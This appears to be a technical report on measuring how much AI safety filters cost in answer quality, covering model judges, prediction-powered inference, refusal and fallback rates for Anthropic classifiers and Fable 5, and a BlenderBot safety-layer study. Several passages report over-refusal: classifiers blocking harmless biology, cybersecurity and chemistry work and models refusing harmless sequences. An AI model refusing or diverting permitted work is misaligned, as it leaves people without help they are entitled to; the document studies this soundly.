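Judges without further training saved at most 12.2%, and GPT-4 did no better on Chatbot Arena than a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on human preferences tripled the saving for one reward model, even though the training data always excluded the model under evaluation. A developer with stored judgements from earlier filters could train a judge this way, as long as none of the training pairs appear in the new test. When Zhou, Song and Zanette used the judges without human answers, even GPT-4 and the fine-tuned reward models had large errors that more data didn't remove.

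Savings for a filter could well be smaller, because Chatbot Arena compares different models, some much better than others. A split pair contains two outputs from one model that may differ only slightly. The developer can estimate ρ from a pilot, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. With 100 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.35, the possible saving ranges from about 3% to 26%.

Human disagreement limits how many human labels a model judge can save. The best possible judge would know what share of readers prefers each output in every pair, but could not predict which readers the developer will ask. For such a judge, ρ² equals the correlation between two people's answers to the same pair. If two readers agree on 70% of pairs, that correlation is 0.4, so even a perfect judge saves only 40% of the labels. Without agreement figures, nobody can calculate this limit for Redwood's stories.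 *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites a paper on evaluating frontier models whose title states a limit: "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data".

### Prediction-powered inference

Many recent papers use a closely related method, *prediction-powered inference*, which also combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. For an average, the original version sets α to 1, so the estimate is the model's average on all pairs plus the average difference between people and the model on the labelled ones. This estimate is unbiased, but if the model is a poor predictor, it can be less precise than the human scores alone. When the human and model scores have equal variance, the combined variance is 2(1 - ρ) times that of the human scores alone, so the method only helps if ρ is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.37, it would need about 27% more human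 labels than ignoring the model. A later version, PPI++, tunes the weight on the predictions to avoid this. For a simple win rate, the result is essentially the control-variates estimate.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes a fixed sampling scheme, in which earlier answers don't influence which comparisons people judge next. A developer who sends people only the pairs on which the model's confidence seems low, or who chooses new pairs after looking at the results, needs a version that accounts for how the pairs were chosen.

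An older kind of correction estimates how often the model makes each type of error. Let q₁ be the chance that the model picks the accepted output when people do, and q₀ the chance that it picks the rejected output when people do. If the model picks the accepted output in a share p of all split pairs, then

w = (p + q₀ - 1)/(q₀ + q₁ - 1).

With both rates at 68.34%, the denominator is 0.37, so any error in p becomes 2.7 times as large. Errors in q₀ and q₁ add to the total error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge is more precise than a purely human evaluation with the same number of human labels, but only for some combinations of q₀, q₁ and w. It also describes human-labelled calibration data as essential.

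Those labels have to be for pairs from the filter under test. A judge's error rates on chatbot answers may not apply to stories, and its error rates on ordinary pairs of stories may not apply to pairs in which one sentence describes a stabbing. Control variates meet this condition if people judge a random sample of the filter's split pairs.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* recommends starting with a simple human sample, organised with the help of automatic scores, and adding corrections only if they improve the result once the full cost of the evaluation is counted. For a filter test that needs 1,040 judgements, a 12% saving is about 125 judgements, which may not justify the work of setting up and checking a model judge. That work is more worthwhile for a developer who tests many filters and can train one judge for all of them.

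A model judge alone may be good enough to discard obviously bad thresholds during development. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human raters with a model when the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined, but treats expert ratings as the standard for judgements about safety. By this reasoning, the final comparison between a filtered system and its base model should include human judgements, with enough control pairs to show that the raters would have noticed a loss in quality.

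## Filters that refuse or hand the request to another model

Most deployed filters refuse or pass the request to a less risky model, rather than draw another output from the same model. Some also check the request and block it before the base model writes anything. The proof for rejection sampling doesn't cover these systems, because the replacement isn't an accepted output from the base model. But a simpler argument shows that human judgements are still needed only for requests that the filter blocks.

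### The cost of a block

Suppose the system returns every output that it doesn't block unchanged. If the test reuses the base model's output, as described earlier, every unblocked request is a tie. For a blocked request, a rater compares the replacement with the blocked output. Let b be the block rate, the share of requests that the filter blocks, and let v be how often people prefer the replacement to the blocked output, with a tie counted as half. Then

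Q = (1 - b)/2 + bv, so C = b(½ - v).

This has the same form as C = R(½ - w), except that v comes from comparing the blocked output with a refusal or another model's answer, while w comes from comparing it with a second output from the same model. If the filter blocks a request before the model answers, the developer has to run the base model without the filter to get the missing output.

The formula holds only if the test reuses the base model's output. Suppose the base model answers a request well 80% of the time and poorly 20% of the time. The filter blocks only the poor answers and returns a refusal, which readers like even less. The filtered system loses every comparison in which it refuses, so C is 20% × ½, or 10 points. If the two systems' outputs were drawn independently, the filtered system would still lose those 20% of comparisons, but it would win the 16% in which it gives a good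 answer and the base model gives a poor one. C would then be only 2 points. Those wins should not be credited to the filter, because the same users would have received the good answer without it.

### Why one number is not enough

As with rejection sampling, the quality cost is at most b/2, half the rate at which the filter acts. A filter that blocks 0.4% of requests has a quality cost of at most 0.2 percentage points, even if every user would have preferred the blocked answer to the refusal.

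A filter that blocks 0.4% of requests and returns a refusal that always loses the comparison has a quality cost of 0.2 points. A filter that sends 10% of requests to another model, whose answers people prefer 48% of the time, has the same quality cost. The first filter leaves four requests in every thousand unanswered, while the second gives one request in ten an answer that is nearly as good. A developer should therefore report b and v separately for a filter that rarely acts.

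Estimating v takes few judgements but many requests. With about 100 judgements, the developer can estimate v to within 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a refusal that nearly always loses from a fallback model that wins 40% of the time. To find 100 blocked requests, the developer needs about 25,000 requests at a block rate of 0.4%, or 200,000 at 0.05%. A service with millions of users receives that many requests quickly.

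Some blocks don't reduce quality because the base model would have refused anyway. A rater would see two refusals and declare a tie. Counting all blocks as losses overstates how much the filter reduces quality, so it is better to count only the refusals that the filter adds.

### Correct blocks and false alarms

A block is correct if the request or the output really was harmful by the developer's rules, and a false alarm if it wasn't. Let c be the share of requests that the filter blocks correctly and f the share that it blocks by mistake, with preference rates v₁ and v₂ for the replacements. The quality cost is then

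C = c(½ - v₁) + f(½ - v₂).

Preference is a sensible measure for wrong refusals, but not for correct ones. Someone who asks for help with a weapon presumably prefers the help to a refusal, so each correct refusal counts as a loss. A filter that correctly refuses 0.1% of requests and wrongly refuses 0.3% has a quality cost of 0.2 points. If the developer improves it to catch twice as many harmful requests, with no new wrong refusals, the cost rises to 0.25 points.

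Asking outside raters to prefer the safe response reverses the problem, because each correct block then counts as a win and the improvement lowers the measured quality loss from 0.1 points to 0.05. Since the result depends on who is asked, correct blocks belong in the safety evaluation, and only false alarms should go to the raters who judge quality. People who know the developer's rules have to sort the blocked outputs first, which also keeps dangerous text away from ordinary raters.

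The distinction matters for rejection sampling too. When Redwood described its project in 2021, a reader commented that on prompts especially likely to lead to violence, harmless continuations might consistently seem unrealistic and fail the 50% goal. Suppose the base model continues such prompts with an injury 90% of the time, and readers prefer the injury to a harmless sentence in 80% of comparisons. A perfect filter, which rejects every injury and nothing else, then has a quality cost of 90% × (80% − 50%), or 27 points, on these prompts. This cost comes from the decision to forbid injuries, and a better classifier can reduce only the cost of false alarms.

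The share of blocks that are false alarms depends heavily on how much of the traffic is harmful. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological sequences for hazards, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% and 37.6%. At Opus's rates, 92% of refusals would be correct if half of all sequences were toxins, but only about 1% would be if one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin. Developers can therefore learn little about what ordinary users will experience from a false-positive rate measured on a test set with many harmful examples, unless they also know how rare harmful requests are.

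### A chatbot with and without a safety layer

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot BlenderBot with and without a blocking filter. A classifier checked the conversation and the chatbot's replies. When it detected something offensive, the system changed the subject, for example by proposing to talk about paddleboarding.

Crowdworkers saw two conversations between a person and a chatbot, one with the safety layer and one without, and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The table gives the results for four of the classifiers and the share of replies in which each system changed the subject during ordinary conversations.

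| Classifier | Replies that changed the subject | Preferred to BlenderBot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety classifier | 2.6% | 45% |
| Safety classifier trained on hostile conversations | 0.3% | 47% |
| Sensitive topics only | 8.0% | 37% |
| Basic safety and sensitive topics | 8.0% | 50% |

Only the 37% figure differs significantly from an even split. Xu and colleagues recommended the classifier trained on hostile conversations, which raised the share of acceptable replies in a deliberately difficult test from 55% to 94.4%.

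Much of the variation has nothing to do with the filter, because the crowdworkers compared separate conversations, not two replies to the same message. If each conversation contained seven replies from the chatbot, a filter that acted at a rate of 0.3% would have affected only about 2% of conversations, for a quality loss of at most 1 point. Most of the measured 3-point loss must then be chance. Xu and colleagues also could not explain why one system in the last two rows of the table scored 13 points higher than the other, when both changed the subject equally often. Reusing BlenderBot's own replies and comparing only the blocked ones with their replacements would have avoided most of this noise.

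The study also suggests that the kind of replacement matters. The team trained two more versions of BlenderBot to respond to offensive language by themselves, one with bland, safe replies and the other by changing the subject. People preferred the first to the original 40% of the time and the second to the original 46% of the time. Xu and colleagues thought that changing the subject was at least an interesting way to continue a conversation.

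### Refusal rates on live traffic

Developers now mostly count how often their filters act. Anthropic has published four such figures for filters that screen for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The first comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the predecessor of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The last two are for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026 that hands blocked requests to a less capable one. None of the figures involved comparing outputs.

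| Filter | What Anthropic counted | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | Refusals beyond the model's own | 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| Classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flagged queries | Production traffic, December 2025 | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch | Sessions with at least one fallback | Early sessions | Under 5% |
| Fable 5 after an update in August 2026 | Change in biology-related fallbacks | Anthropic's products | About 85% fewer |

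The 0.38% figure comes from about 19 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. If every added refusal lost its comparison, quality fell by about 0.19 points. The rate also depends on how much the rules forbid. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. An earlier prototype, tuned to resist attacks almost regardless of side effects, refused about 44% of the traffic.

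*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the earlier figure is the share of conversations with an added refusal, while the newer one is the share of individual queries refused, whether or not the model would have refused by itself. The newer paper tested its own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. Most of the drop from 0.38% must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or the change in what Anthropic counted.

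A filter's measured refusal rate also depends on the traffic used to test it. Anthropic set the thresholds of the older design and one newer design so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. A developer who compared them only on WildChat would have missed that the older design refuses ordinary users almost twice as often.

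The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter scores real traffic without acting on it. This setting is ideal for measuring v because the base model has already written the answers the filter would have blocked. Specialists could have removed the harmful answers, and raters could then have compared the rest with the refusals that would have replaced them. The paper reports only the flag rate, which combines correct blocks and false alarms.

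The August update gives some idea of how common false alarms had been. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the change substantially reduces false positives, and Anthropic expects far fewer fallbacks on everyday matters such as understanding symptoms or interpreting lab results. If the new filter catches every harmful request the old one did, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms. But a relative reduction doesn't show how many remain. The same is true of the roughly 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions per session that some users could see, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says only that most requests to two other models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, don't trigger a fallback.

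### What a fallback costs

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic called a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which in the formula means that v is well above zero. This is plausible, but the announcement reports no comparison of the two.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Later answers come from the weaker model even if the requests are harmless, so the filter also affects answers it doesn't block. The formula still works if the developer treats a whole conversation as one unit, because conversations without a block are identical with and without the filter, and raters compare the others as a whole. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is therefore more useful here than a rate per request would be. It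 limits the quality cost to 2.5 points.

The launch announcement also gives a hint about v for one kind of request. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. If v were 20% for all fallbacks, a fallback rate of 5% would lower the win rate by 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for refusals that always lose. But proposing new hypotheses is demanding, and the two models probably differ much less when they explain a blood test.

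Companies that test language models now often have to test the fallback model too. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" a score of 60 and Opus 4.8 alone a score of 56. These scores describe what customers can buy, but measuring how much the filter lowers quality would require a score for Fable 5 without its safeguards on the same tasks.

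Results from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of practical tasks, allow a rough estimate of how much diverting tasks to another model lowers the pass rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% on all tasks together. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would also have passed 22.8% of those, the fallback lowered the overall pass rate by 0.8 points.

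That assumption may be wrong, since the diverted tasks could be easier or harder than the rest. Opus 4.8 alone passed only 15.8% of tasks, which suggests that the diverted ones were slightly easier and that the real loss was a little larger. To find out, someone would have to run the unfiltered model on the diverted tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without the safeguards describes a model the public cannot use. This is true, but both scores are needed to measure the quality lost to a filter, because the loss is the difference between them. In practice, only Anthropic and the partners it gives Mythos 5 to can make the comparison.

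A model's benchmark score can depend more on how refusals are counted than on the model's ability. The article reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, or from second place to 94th. If the lower score comes from counting blocked questions as wrong, the safeguards must have blocked at least about 38% of the questions. *BioFirewall* describes leaving refusals out of the calculation instead. Because the models refused toxins more often than harmless sequences, this choice changed the share of toxins they appeared to detect by a factor of about ten.

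Outsiders can estimate b only if they can see when a filter acts. Otherwise, they will treat the replacement as the model's normal answer. Fable 5 labels each answer with the model that wrote it, so users can count the fallbacks. But its safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models were at first invisible. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

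### What an average block rate hides

Blocks are concentrated in a few kinds of work. On its help page, Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development, and says cybersecurity workers should expect high fallback rates. The 2025 classifiers showed a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry-related requests than on ordinary traffic.

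An average over all users can hide such a problem. Suppose biologists account for 2% of sessions and get a fallback in 90% of them, while everyone else gets one in 1%. The overall fallback rate is 2.8%. If v is 20%, the quality cost is about 0.8 points on average but 27 points for the biologists. A developer should therefore report b and v for each profession the filter is likely to affect.

The material a filter checks also affects the block rate. Fable 5's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so they can block a request because of text the user never typed. A test of only typed prompts would miss these blocks.

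Comparing finished texts leaves out interruptions and delays. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* scores an answer as the model writes it and stops the text when the score passes a threshold. The user may then have only half a computer program, which can be less useful than a refusal at the start. Raters should see exactly what the user saw, including the point where the answer stopped. They still won't experience the wait while a second model restarts the task, or the charge for the unfinished text, so the developer has to measure these separately.

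Finally, users whose requests are blocked too often may leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different language models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. When users leave for this reason, the filter looks better than it is. If half of the biologists in the example stopped using the system, the overall fallback rate would fall from 2.8% to 1.9% even though the filter had not changed. To avoid this error, a developer can keep a sample of requests from before the filter was introduced and run every later version of the filter on it.
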